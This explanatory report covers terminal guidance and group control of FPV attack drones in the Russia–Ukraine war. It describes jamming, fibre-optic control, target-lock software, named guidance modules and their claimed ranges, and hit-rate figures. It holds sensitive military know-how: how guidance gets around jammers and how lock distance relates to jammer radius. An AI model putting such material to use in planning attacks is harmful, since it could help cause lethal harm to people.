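# Terminal guidance and one-operator multi-drone strikes in the Russia–Ukraine war

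## Why do attack drones lose their pilots near the target?

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies using live video from a camera in the drone's nose. Russian and Ukrainian forces began using them in battle in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, and by 2023 both armies depended on them. Most carry an explosive charge and crash into the target, though some drop bombs and return. Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

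A typical FPV drone depends on a radio link, which tends to fail in the last kilometre, when the drone is low, close to enemy jammers and the pilot most needs to steer it. Since about 2024, both sides have therefore fitted some attack drones with terminal guidance, an onboard computer that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has marked. Ukrainian units have also begun to use group control, in which one operator directs several drones through one interface. An early reported case, from September 2025, involved three drones and software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer.

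### One attack flown by hand

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he writes that in good conditions about 15 minutes passed between the request for a strike and the impact.

According to RSI Europe, a company that makes drones and trains crews, the core crew consists of a navigator, a pilot and an explosives engineer. The navigator, who usually leads, receives the target from the command post and gives the pilot directions to it. The explosives engineer mounts and connects the charge, and often has to leave cover to do it. At this stage, Jajcay's team found that about a quarter of the drones it received had a fault that kept them on the ground. Even with a working drone, the crew might wait half an hour for a free radio frequency.

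The pilot puts on video goggles and takes off. The cheap models have no compass or satellite navigation, so he finds his way by knowing the ground and listening to the navigator, who watches the same video and often a second picture from a reconnaissance drone overhead. RSI Europe's analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas gives "to the right of that tree" as an example of the navigator's instructions, and adds that the pilot may never see the target himself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the same division of labour. In the final dive, the pilot corrects the course by hand until the picture disappears.

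The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a single pilot who finds the target, decides and strikes within seconds, with no second person to confirm what the target is. This fits a lone soldier with a drone better than the Ukrainian teams above, where a navigator has usually studied the target from another angle. In the last seconds of a dive, though, a navigator has little time to tell the pilot anything the pilot could still act on.

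### Jamming

Jamming means broadcasting strong radio noise on a drone's frequencies to drown out the pilot's commands, the video or the satellite navigation signal. If the drone has no satellite receiver, jamming can affect only the commands and the video.

CSIS describes two types of Russian jammer. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200–300 metres. Long-range jammers run on large generators and disrupt links over much wider areas. Ukraine's long-distance drones must cross a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 km wide along the border. Equipment now fits less neatly into these two types. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper, finds that forces have largely replaced large dedicated platforms with scattered antennas and power units.

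How much an onboard computer can help depends on the size of the jammed zone. If jamming reaches 300 metres around a target, a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses that distance in about 11 seconds. If the pilot can mark the target from outside the zone, the computer only has to guide the drone for those seconds. But when jamming covers a whole stretch of front, the pilot may lose the drone long before any target comes into view. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the head of a Ukrainian drone maker complained in the summer of 2024 that the Russians had placed their jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets.

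By Jajcay's count, 31 percent of his team's sorties failed because of enemy jamming, about 3 percent because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3 percent because another drone, friendly or hostile, was using the same channel. These figures come from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. Commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when the crew was almost certain that jammers were active, which raised the figures, but leaving out the missions that the crew refused for that reason lowered them.

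Ukrainian forces lose drones to their own jamming partly because soldiers are afraid. Infantry and vehicles carry small jammers, and soldiers who hear a drone switch them on without waiting to learn whose it is. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Watling found that units sometimes have to coordinate their jammers and radios platoon by platoon.

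### Terrain, delay and moving targets

An attack drone can lose contact with its pilot even when no jammer is nearby. Its radio link needs a fairly clear line between the two antennas, and the point at which terrain cuts that line is the radio horizon. A drone high above a field may have a clear path to a pilot several kilometres away, but a hill, a row of houses or a wood can block that path as the drone descends towards a vehicle. Jajcay's pilots were often up to 10 km from the target, and they could not reach some targets simply because a tall building was in the way. Pilots sometimes made the drone climb, pointed it at the target and relied on momentum after the signal was lost, but this works poorly against a doorway or a basement entrance.

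The radio horizon also affects where the crew can sit. Dmytro Filatov, who commands a Ukrainian assault regiment, told the broadcaster 24 Kanal that crews of radio-controlled FPV drones have to launch from high ground, where the enemy finds them more easily. The interview appeared in Russian as *Не только РЭБ* ("Not only electronic warfare").

Video delay is another difficulty, and published accounts of it conflict. CSIS gives a figure of two to three seconds. Watling, writing about supply vehicles that soldiers drive remotely from the rear, says that a two-second delay does little harm at 12–15 km/h but would probably make an FPV pilot crash. Watling's account is more plausible for ordinary flying, because a pilot can't steer a fast, unstable quadcopter through trees using video that is two seconds old. The CSIS figure may describe a badly degraded link. Shorter delays still reduce accuracy,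 since a truck at 60 km/h moves about 17 metres every second.

The direction of approach also affects how hard a moving target is to hit. A drone that chases a vehicle from behind closes slowly, which gives the pilot time to react when the driver turns. In a head-on approach, the two close so fast that the pilot has to guess where they will meet. If the target crosses the drone's path, the pilot has to keep realigning all the way in, possibly while the video is breaking up.

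### Relays, cable and onboard guidance

The most direct remedy is a better radio link. A crew can hang a relay on a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attacking drone, which gets the signal over a hill. Radios that hop between frequencies are harder to jam, though they were still rare on FPV drones when Jajcay served. With either remedy, the pilot still flies by hand until impact. A relay also requires a larger crew because, according to RSI Europe, it needs its own pilot for the whole operation to position it, bring it back and change its batteries. A jammer beside the target can still interfere, because the attacking drone's receiver is very close to it by the end of the flight.

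Some drones replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, a glass fibre thinner than fishing line that unwinds as the drone flies and carries commands and video. There is no radio signal to jam, and the picture stays clear down to the ground. Filatov notes that the crew can also launch from a safer, lower position. A drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. Russia first used such drones at scale in August 2024 against Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*.

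Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a usual range of 15–25 km, though some teams work at 40–50 km. Ukrainian soldiers told the newspaper that some batches were defective and that reliable drones were in short supply, even after the state had delivered 352,000 drones since July 2025.

The fibre-optic cable snags on obstacles, and a drone that circles or doubles back can tangle it. Jajcay, who never flew a fibre-optic drone, reports that several operators resisted using them and that 10 km of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone. Ukraine has since fielded a fence-like device that catches and cuts the fibre, as Chapple reports in *'Smart Barbed Wire'* for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Watling says that the enemy can still detect and strike pilots who use fibre-optic drones.

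It is hard to say how many drones now fly on fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that no more than 15 percent of drones along the whole front did. In May, a Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media (2026) wrote that troops were using cable less because the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These statements can all be true, because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and the soldier was giving an impression. Deliveries suggest growth, as the Defence Ministry took less than four months of 2026 to deliver 92 percent of the previous year's total (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*).

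A fibre-optic cable running out behind the drone keeps a pilot in control until impact. But the pilot has to wear goggles and steer for the entire flight, so can't look after a second drone.

Onboard guidance lets a drone finish its attack after a jammer or a hill cuts the link to its pilot. The pilot flies to the area, finds the target and marks it, and the computer then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone for the last seconds. Once the link is gone, the pilot cannot correct the drone or call it off. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble making this work in 2024 and early 2025 and turned instead to control by cable, which was simpler and could be built in quantity.

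If a computer flies the final approach, the pilot can in principle turn to another drone. For Ukraine, that possibility matters almost as much as overcoming the jamming.

### Too few people for each drone

Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat, which CSIS calls an existential necessity for the armed forces. Watling reports that recruitment shortfalls have weakened Ukraine's defences and made it rely more heavily on drones.

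Yet even the smallest drones can need as many as six people to control and maintain them, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist of March 2026. RSI Europe's rule is that each FPV drone needs its own full team, so flying six at once takes six teams. At three people per team, that is 18 people, not counting relay pilots, drivers or the two or three people who run a reconnaissance drone. Someone at a higher level also has to coordinate them all.

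The basic Ukrainian pilot's course lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay thought its graduates still needed practice at the front. By contrast, CSIS says soldiers can learn to operate drones with automated targeting and navigation in half an hour to a day. The enemy also targets pilots, who have to stay in one place while they fly. Watling writes that Russian strikes on them have pushed crews back, and that most FPV kills now happen within 3 km either side of the forward Ukrainian positions.

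Even if Ukraine had more crews, they would not solve every problem. Jajcay saw as many as a dozen teams compete for a handful of frequencies. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* adds that Russian countermeasures already limit Ukraine's ability to concentrate FPV drones at a chosen time and place. Watling watched operators who could see far more targets than they could hit. Having one person direct several drones would ease the shortage of pilots, but people would still have to arm each drone, carry it forward and repair it, so one pilot directing six drones would not reduce the staff needed from 18 people to three.

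### Remote control, automation, autonomy and swarms

Under remote control, a person steers the machine throughout, by radio or cable. Automation means that the machine carries out steps that people have programmed, such as holding its height and direction. CSIS uses the American military's definition of autonomy, which is the ability to reach a goal alone, or with minimal supervision, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a narrower term, "autonomous weapon system", as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

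Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of either term when CSIS did its interviews, and Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed system "autonomous". In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, a label that can mislead because people were steering all of the machines remotely. CSIS also sometimes uses "autonomous" loosely, as when it describes a "fully autonomous strike" by a drone whose pilot has picked out and marked the target.

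"Swarm" is also used loosely. Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves, for instance so that they do not all dive at the same vehicle. Three drones that each wait for a separate order from the same person are under group control but are not a swarm. CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine in early 2025. A year later, The Economist described Ukrainian suppliers whose swarming systems were already in use on a small scale. It counted among these a system whose drones fly to an area, circle there in radio contact with one another and wait for an operator to tell them what to hit.

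## How does a drone lock on to a target and finish the attack without its pilot?

An attack with terminal guidance depends on the target lock, when the pilot hands a marked target over to the onboard computer. The computer steers using the drone's camera, so it needs neither satellite navigation nor the radio link.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there. Another pilot had already tried to attack twice with ordinary FPV drones, but jammers stopped both drones. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

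With the drone high above the village, Lipa pointed one of its two cameras at the eastern side of a building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture against a digital map and agreed it was the right one. Lipa flipped a switch and the Bumblebee began to descend. The link failed on the way down, but the drone kept correcting its heading and speed until it hit an outer wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the impact. It remained unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

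Two people chose the warehouse and the computer guided the drone to it, but one hit after two failures proves little about the guidance in general. A warehouse is also about the easiest target there is, since it is large and doesn't move.

### From take-off to target lock

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems in early 2025. Its pilot flies to the area while watching live video, with an enlarged picture in one corner of the screen. If the link becomes too noisy before any target is in sight, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. This keeps the drone from crashing as it flies through the jamming, until the pilot has a usable picture again. Cruise mode does not search for targets during that time.

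Other makers offer the same function. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* lists a cruise mode as the first of the module's three flight modes.

The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye, and locks on. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS with its TFL-1 module. The pilot spotted a moving truck in the enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One program then tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

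NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a similar test that its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. An unarmed drone locked on to a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The signal drops several times early in the flight. A menu then appears with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the text on the screen has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The recording doesn't show whether the crew decided to attack in those six seconds, which is very little time, or had chosen the target long before the menu appeared,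 as Lipa and Bober had.

The pilot's lock-on distance depends on both the camera and the enemy's jammers. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, told Janes in June 2024 that operators typically selected the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate.

### What the pilot can still change or stop

Until the drone locks on to a target, the pilot has the same control as on any FPV drone and can turn away or pick another. How the handover works varies by system. Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, takes over when the pilot approves an autonomous attack. The manufacturer TAF Drones, now TAF Industries, describes its Last Mile module as a backup whose homing, according to the Kyiv Post, takes control when the drone loses communication.

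While the link holds, the pilot can still intervene after the lock. With VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections to the drone's path, for instance towards a particular part of a vehicle. On the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone that TAF sells with TFL-1, the operator can move the aim point or correct the attack until the link is lost, according to 24 Kanal's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* ("Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing the link"). Last Mile has a function for aborting the attack in flight.

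In good conditions, the pilot can stop the attack at the last moment, as The New York Times saw at a demonstration of Underdog in western Ukraine. A test pilot named Janusz placed a square cursor over a black SUV less than a mile away, locked on and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived, and within seconds it was almost at the windshield. Janusz took back control and banked away. He climbed, turned and did it again, and for half an hour the SUV's driver failed to shake the drone off.

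Without a link, he could not have stopped any of them. If a family car pulls up beside the target ten seconds before impact, the drone flies on. The pilot probably won't know about the car, because he has lost the video too. A second drone overhead may still be filming, as at Borysivka, but the crew watching its video can no longer affect the attack.

The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that safeguards keep the drones from going rogue and that humans select the target. This account covers the moment of the lock, but not what happens if the operator changes their mind or the situation on the ground changes after the link is lost.

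### Following a picture and recognising an object

The simplest kind of lock tracks a small patch of the video image. When the pilot puts the cursor on a vehicle, the software stores the appearance of that patch. It then searches each new frame for the area that most resembles the patch, and the drone steers towards it. The patch grows and changes as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating its stored copy. It can track a truck, a doorway or a bush without identifying it, as long as the object stands out from its surroundings.

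NORDA calls its version "pixel lock". During the demonstration, Janusz turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the cursor briefly indicated that he could lock on to it. That kind of software does not distinguish the pilot's own van from an enemy truck, so the pilot has to make that judgement before he locks on.

For automatic target recognition, developers train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on many pictures of objects such as tanks, trucks and people. The network can then find the same kinds of object in new pictures. CSIS divides the process into detection (there is something here), classification (it is probably a truck) and tracking. Locking on to a patch of the image requires only tracking.

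Target-recognition software compares the camera picture with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link"). The Ukrainian system ZIR can identify infantry, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Such software may correctly label a vehicle as a minivan but have no information about whether soldiers or villagers are inside.

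Many products mix the two methods. With TFL-1, the pilot marks the target by hand, and a neural network then keeps redrawing the target's outline during the approach. This makes the lock harder to break, because the network can still recognize a vehicle that has turned side-on and no longer looks like the original patch. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025) ("Ukrainian FPV drones have received AI guidance"), which relays a report in Le Monde, lists separate modes for manual flight, AI guidance and a further level of neural network for vehicles.

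Recognition matters more when it runs before the lock. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* (2024) describes an early test. Software from the volunteer group Wild Hornets outlined every person in the picture in green, and the outline around the person under the crosshairs turned red when the drone began tracking.

By late 2026, companies were offering terminal guidance as a product. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes AURA AI, a module that draws rectangles around possible targets and tells classes of vehicle apart. Once the operator confirms the attack, the drone completes it. TAF says two Ukrainian brigades have used the module in combat.

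NORDA has prepared a similar version of Underdog. According to InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026) ("Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics showed an optical navigation system for drones"), its network distinguishes nine classes of target. It highlights targets on the pilot's screen while the link lasts, and the pilot can switch between them before approving an attack. In November 2026 the company was still finishing a pre-release version.

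The pilot approves every attack in both systems. With a pixel lock, he picks out the target himself, whereas recognition software marks candidates with rectangles before he chooses one. TAF's product manager, Andriy Atamanenko, says the rectangles show pilots targets they might otherwise miss. This helps a tired pilot with a bad picture, but it also draws his eye to whatever the software has marked, including objects it has misidentified.

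Software that can find and label several objects needs little change to choose one and attack it without a person's approval. A tracker that only follows a patch of the image can't do this, because it can't recognize objects. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told the New York Times that his firm had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls.

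NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bigun, plans fully autonomous strike missions for early 2027 that combine recognition and terminal guidance with navigation that works without GPS. SmallSat News (2026) describes another combination, in which a program called SwarmOS detects targets and divides them among several drones, then Underdog carries out each final approach.

These are plans and companies' descriptions. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) judged in March that military AI in Ukraine was still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in the decision. However, DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) claims that a Russian drone chose its own target that July.

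Recognition also has a shorter range. CSIS found that it had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. Bigun says that NORDA's optical guidance on fixed-wing drones already locks on to moving targets from much farther away than recognition models usually can. He is describing his own product, but the claim makes sense, because a program can follow a dark speck along a road long before anyone can tell what it is. At the longest ranges, someone may therefore need to identify the target first by other means, such as a reconnaissance drone.

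### How the main systems compare

Ukrainian units fly hundreds of types of drone, and most of the companies here sell a separate module that other manufacturers can fit. In *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, Ukraine's Arms Monitor quotes NORDA describing Underdog as a universal module that works with most platforms. Almost all the performance figures come from the makers, who choose the test conditions. When Vyriy, one of Ukraine's big drone manufacturers, adopted TFL-1 in 2025, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. As late as July 2026, 24 Kanal reported that the developers gave no details of their test methods.

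The claimed lock distances have grown, though unevenly. Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres of an attack, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software had extended this to 2,000 metres. In November 2026 the company still gave a figure of 2,000 metres for moving targets in good weather.

The reported range of The Fourth Law's guidance module varies with the drone and its camera. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit tried the TFL-1 module said in 2025 that it held a moving target from 400 metres. The makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance now claim up to 1 km, while 24 Kanal gives 50–800 metres for the night version of The Fourth Law's own Lupynis drone. NPR reported in October 2026 that the module takes over for the last 500 metres.

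TAF's Last Mile is the most modest system and the most informative example, because the company published separate figures for stationary and moving targets. Khomenko and Frolova's *Ukraine to Mass-Produce "Last Mile" Smart Drone System That Locks Onto Targets* gives 500 metres for a stationary target and 150 metres for a moving one, in winds of up to 10 metres per second. These figures date from June 2025, when TAF was preparing for mass production. A year later TAF was selling the Kolibri 10 Advance with TFL-1, and by autumn also with AURA AI. Neither module is TAF's own, which suggests that Last Mile had not met all of the company's needs.

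The figures for VGI-9 and ZIR are harder to update and date from early 2025. CSIS reported that ZIR locked on from 1 km away, operated autonomously up to 3 km away and hit within about 90 cm. The 3 km figure is ambiguous and could be the distance over which the drone keeps following a target or the distance it can fly without its pilot.

The Fourth Law has been the most open about price, telling CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that a Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1 cost $448 in September 2025, about 10 percent more than without it. That puts the guidance at roughly $40, a little below the company's range. The Lupynis, which has a thermal camera for night flying, costs 48,000 hryvnias, about 2.6 times the price of the Vyriy-10 with the same module.

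An auto-targeting module that Ukrainian companies unveiled for interceptor drones costs $300 alone and about $800 with its thermal camera, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian companies unveil camera with auto-targeting module against Shahed attack drones* (2025).

The Bumblebee and the Hornet are complete drones, both from ventures backed by Eric Schmidt. The Bumblebee's manufacturer claimed in a pamphlet that it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told the New York Times that they had flown thousands more since. The Hornet, which came into heavy use a year later, is a fixed-wing drone built to hit supply trucks far behind the front. It has a two-metre wingspan and a range of more than 100 km.

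The Hornet has the least transparent guidance of the systems here. Videos show a red square around a truck and then the drone diving, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint from FRANCE 24, could not establish how much of the decision the software makes. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

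| System | Claimed lock distance | Target speed | Price | Scale of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 | — | up to 80 km/h | — | among the most widely used in early 2025 | CSIS |
| TFL-1 | up to 1 km | up to 80 km/h | $50–100 per module | about 20 brigades in November 2025 | 24 Kanal, CSIS, Інше ТВ |
| Underdog | up to 2 km in good weather | — | — | over 50,000 modules by the end of 2025 | InternetUA, The New York Times |
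| ZIR | 1 km | up to 64 km/h | — | — | CSIS |
| Last Mile | 500 m stationary, 150 m moving | up to 60 km/h | — | — | Khomenko and Frolova |
| Bumblebee | — | — | — | over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | The New York Times |
| Hornet | — | — | $6,000 per drone | — | Modern Ghana |

A dash means that the source gives no figure.

Western governments have paid for some of the largest orders. In 2025 the American-German software firm Auterion promised Ukraine 33,000 of its Skynode guidance modules by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* says the Skynode S can follow moving targets at up to 1 km. Janes (2026) reports that in July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall began delivering another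 50,000 German-funded drones with this system.

In 2024, Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. The NORDA and Auterion figures add up to about 133,000 modules and drones, some promised but not yet delivered. That is a large increase, but still a small number compared with the millions of FPV drones Ukraine makes each year. Sales of TFL-1, VGI-9 and other systems would raise the total by an unknown amount.

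It is therefore uncertain how common terminal guidance has become. In September 2025, The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most drones at the front to have such systems within six to nine months. In December, the New York Times found that drones under full human control were "far more abundant". Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and to spring 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

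By September 2026 the National Guard flew most of its drones on fibre-optic cable, which is hard to reconcile with "everywhere". That may be changing. In Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, Azhnyuk says a shortage of the cable is pushing manufacturers and units towards autonomous guidance. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but cable prices have risen.

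### From lock to impact in seconds

Lock distances are easier to judge as flight times. At 120 km/h, the top speed the makers give for several of these systems, a drone covers about 33 metres per second, while a vehicle at 60 km/h covers about 17. The table assumes that the drone flies exactly the distance at which it locked on.

| Lock distance | Time to impact | How far the vehicle moves |
|---|---|---|
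| 150 m | 4.5 seconds | 75 m |
| 500 m | 15 seconds | 250 m |
| 1 km | 30 seconds | 500 m |
| 2 km | 60 seconds | 1 km |

These times depend heavily on the vehicle's direction of travel. If it drives straight towards the drone, the gap closes at 180 km/h, and a lock at 500 metres leaves 10 seconds before impact. If it drives away, the gap closes at only 60 km/h and the same lock leaves 30 seconds, during which the vehicle covers another 500 metres. A Lupynis cruising at 60 km/h would have to speed up to catch that vehicle. The Hornet can strike at 200 km/h and would cover 1 km in 18 seconds.

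TAF's lock-on distance of 150 metres for a moving target leaves under 5 seconds of flight, and it falls inside the 200–300 metre radius of the portable jammers that protect valuable vehicles. For a pilot to lock on to a moving truck carrying such a jammer, the drone would have to send him a usable picture from well inside the jammed zone, which it often can't do. At 500 metres, he can lock on while the drone is still outside the zone. For moving targets, the 2025 version of Last Mile would therefore have helped more when terrain blocked the signal or the link failed in the final dive than when the target itself carried a jammer.

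A lock at 2 km avoids that problem but creates others. From that distance, a truck five metres long spans about a seventh of a degree, which is less than a third of the width of the full moon and a quarter of what the truck spans at 500 metres. So the pilot who locks on early usually has a poorer picture of the target, unless magnification or another drone makes up for it. He also commits to the attack earlier. In the minute before impact, a vehicle at 60 km/h can drive a kilometre, possibly into a village, and if the link has been lost, nobody can break off the attack.

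### How a lock fails

The New York Times points out that the Underdog test near the cow pastures was easy, because it took place in daylight, the SUV drove slowly, and no branches or power lines stood in the way. The drone also kept the SUV in view throughout and had only one vehicle to follow. In a convoy of trucks, the software has several similar patches of the image to choose from. If the marked truck passes behind another one, the software may lose it or pick up the wrong vehicle when they separate. Object recognition may not prevent this, because both vehicles are trucks.

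A pilot can notice a tracking error and take over only while the link works. If the link is lost, such an error leaves the drone either attacking the wrong object or with nothing to follow. Press accounts of TFL-1, Underdog and Last Mile leave out whether a drone with nothing to follow flies straight on, searches or climbs away, although this matters a good deal to anyone nearby.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness all make the cameras less effective, according to CSIS, and smoke can also hide a target. Thermal cameras help at night but raise the drone's price. Many FPV drones still use analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, but its resolution is poor. The onboard computer gets its picture straight from the camera, so jamming doesn't affect that picture, but the pilot has to choose the target from a noisy radio feed. An engineer in the Ukrainian unit Nemesis, which bought 100 TFL-1 modules,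 said the system needed better cameras to recognise people with confidence.

Decoys cause trouble earlier, when the target is chosen. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery, and a drone that locks on to one is wasted even if the lock is perfect. With a pixel lock, the decoy has to fool only the pilot, but recognition software may mistake it for a real target first and show it to the pilot already labelled as one.

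CSIS says that AI can spot decoys and camouflage that people miss, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. These can both be true, since a network may recognize the decoys in its training images but be fooled by new ones. That fits CSIS's finding that developers have to keep retraining their models on recent footage.

The companies behind the $300 interceptor module state a detection accuracy of 80 percent. They don't explain how they measured it, but it may mean that the software misses one drone in five. Detecting trucks among houses, trees and wrecks is harder than detecting a drone against the sky, where there is little else to mistake for the target.

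Technicians, including the captain who integrates new technology into the brigade that flew the Borysivka attack, told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Their judgement is more credible than most of the makers' figures because they use the equipment and have no reason to disparage it.

Some of the lost accuracy concerns where on the target the drone hits. Operators told CSIS that they expect a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. VGI-9 can disable a tank this way without destroying it. TAF claims an accuracy of up to one metre against stationary targets, similar to ZIR's 90 cm. An error of that size hardly matters against a van, but it can let the crew of an armoured vehicle drive away. The pilot can correct the aim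 during the approach if he still has a link. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps following the point it was already tracking.

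## How much does target lock improve the hit rate?

Target lock probably raises the share of FPV drones that hit, especially where jamming or terrain would otherwise cut the pilot's connection to the drone in the last few hundred metres. The size of the gain is much less certain. The most widely repeated figure, a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, comes from interviews, not a published count of flights. The two counts available for the TFL-1 module cover 30 launches in total. An official Ukrainian test in September 2026 gave seven companies' systems the same task, but it took place outside combat and included no hand-flown drones for comparison.

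### The rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent

CSIS published these figures in March 2025, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies said the numbers were correct. But they work in one small industry and may all have heard the numbers from each other, so their agreement adds less support than independent reports would. CSIS doesn't give the number of flights behind either percentage.

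CSIS also says autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but this matches only the low end of the range its own figures imply. An increase from 20 to 70 percent is a factor of 3.5, while an increase from 10 to 80 percent is a factor of 8.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* concluded that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if the total number of drones stays the same and half of them hit three or four times as often, the number of hits rises only by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

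The improvement depends on the skill of the operator who would otherwise be flying. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70–80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled operators achieve. A brigade that gives guided drones to novices could therefore report a far larger gain than one that gives the same drones to its best crews.

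Similar numbers were circulating before guided drones were common. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV that most FPV units hit with 30–50 percent of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted around 80 percent for AI-operated drones, almost the same as the CSIS result eight months later. Perhaps he was right, but some interviewees may have been repeating what the industry already expected.

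Makarchuk also said that hit rates were constantly falling as jamming increased. This could explain why a hit rate of 30–50 percent was reported for most units in 2024 but only for skilled operators in early 2025.

### What one team's losses imply

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's hand-flown drones, and 43 percent of their sorties ended in a hit, meaning that the drone struck its intended target and exploded. But most of the sorties were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck, and many of those were presumably no longer moving. Less than a tenth of the team's missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have carried out.

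The 43 percent also leaves out missions that commanders requested and the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Counting those lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which means the team declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. If the operators who spoke to CSIS also counted declined missions, their 10 to 15 percent is closer to Jajcay's experience than it looks.

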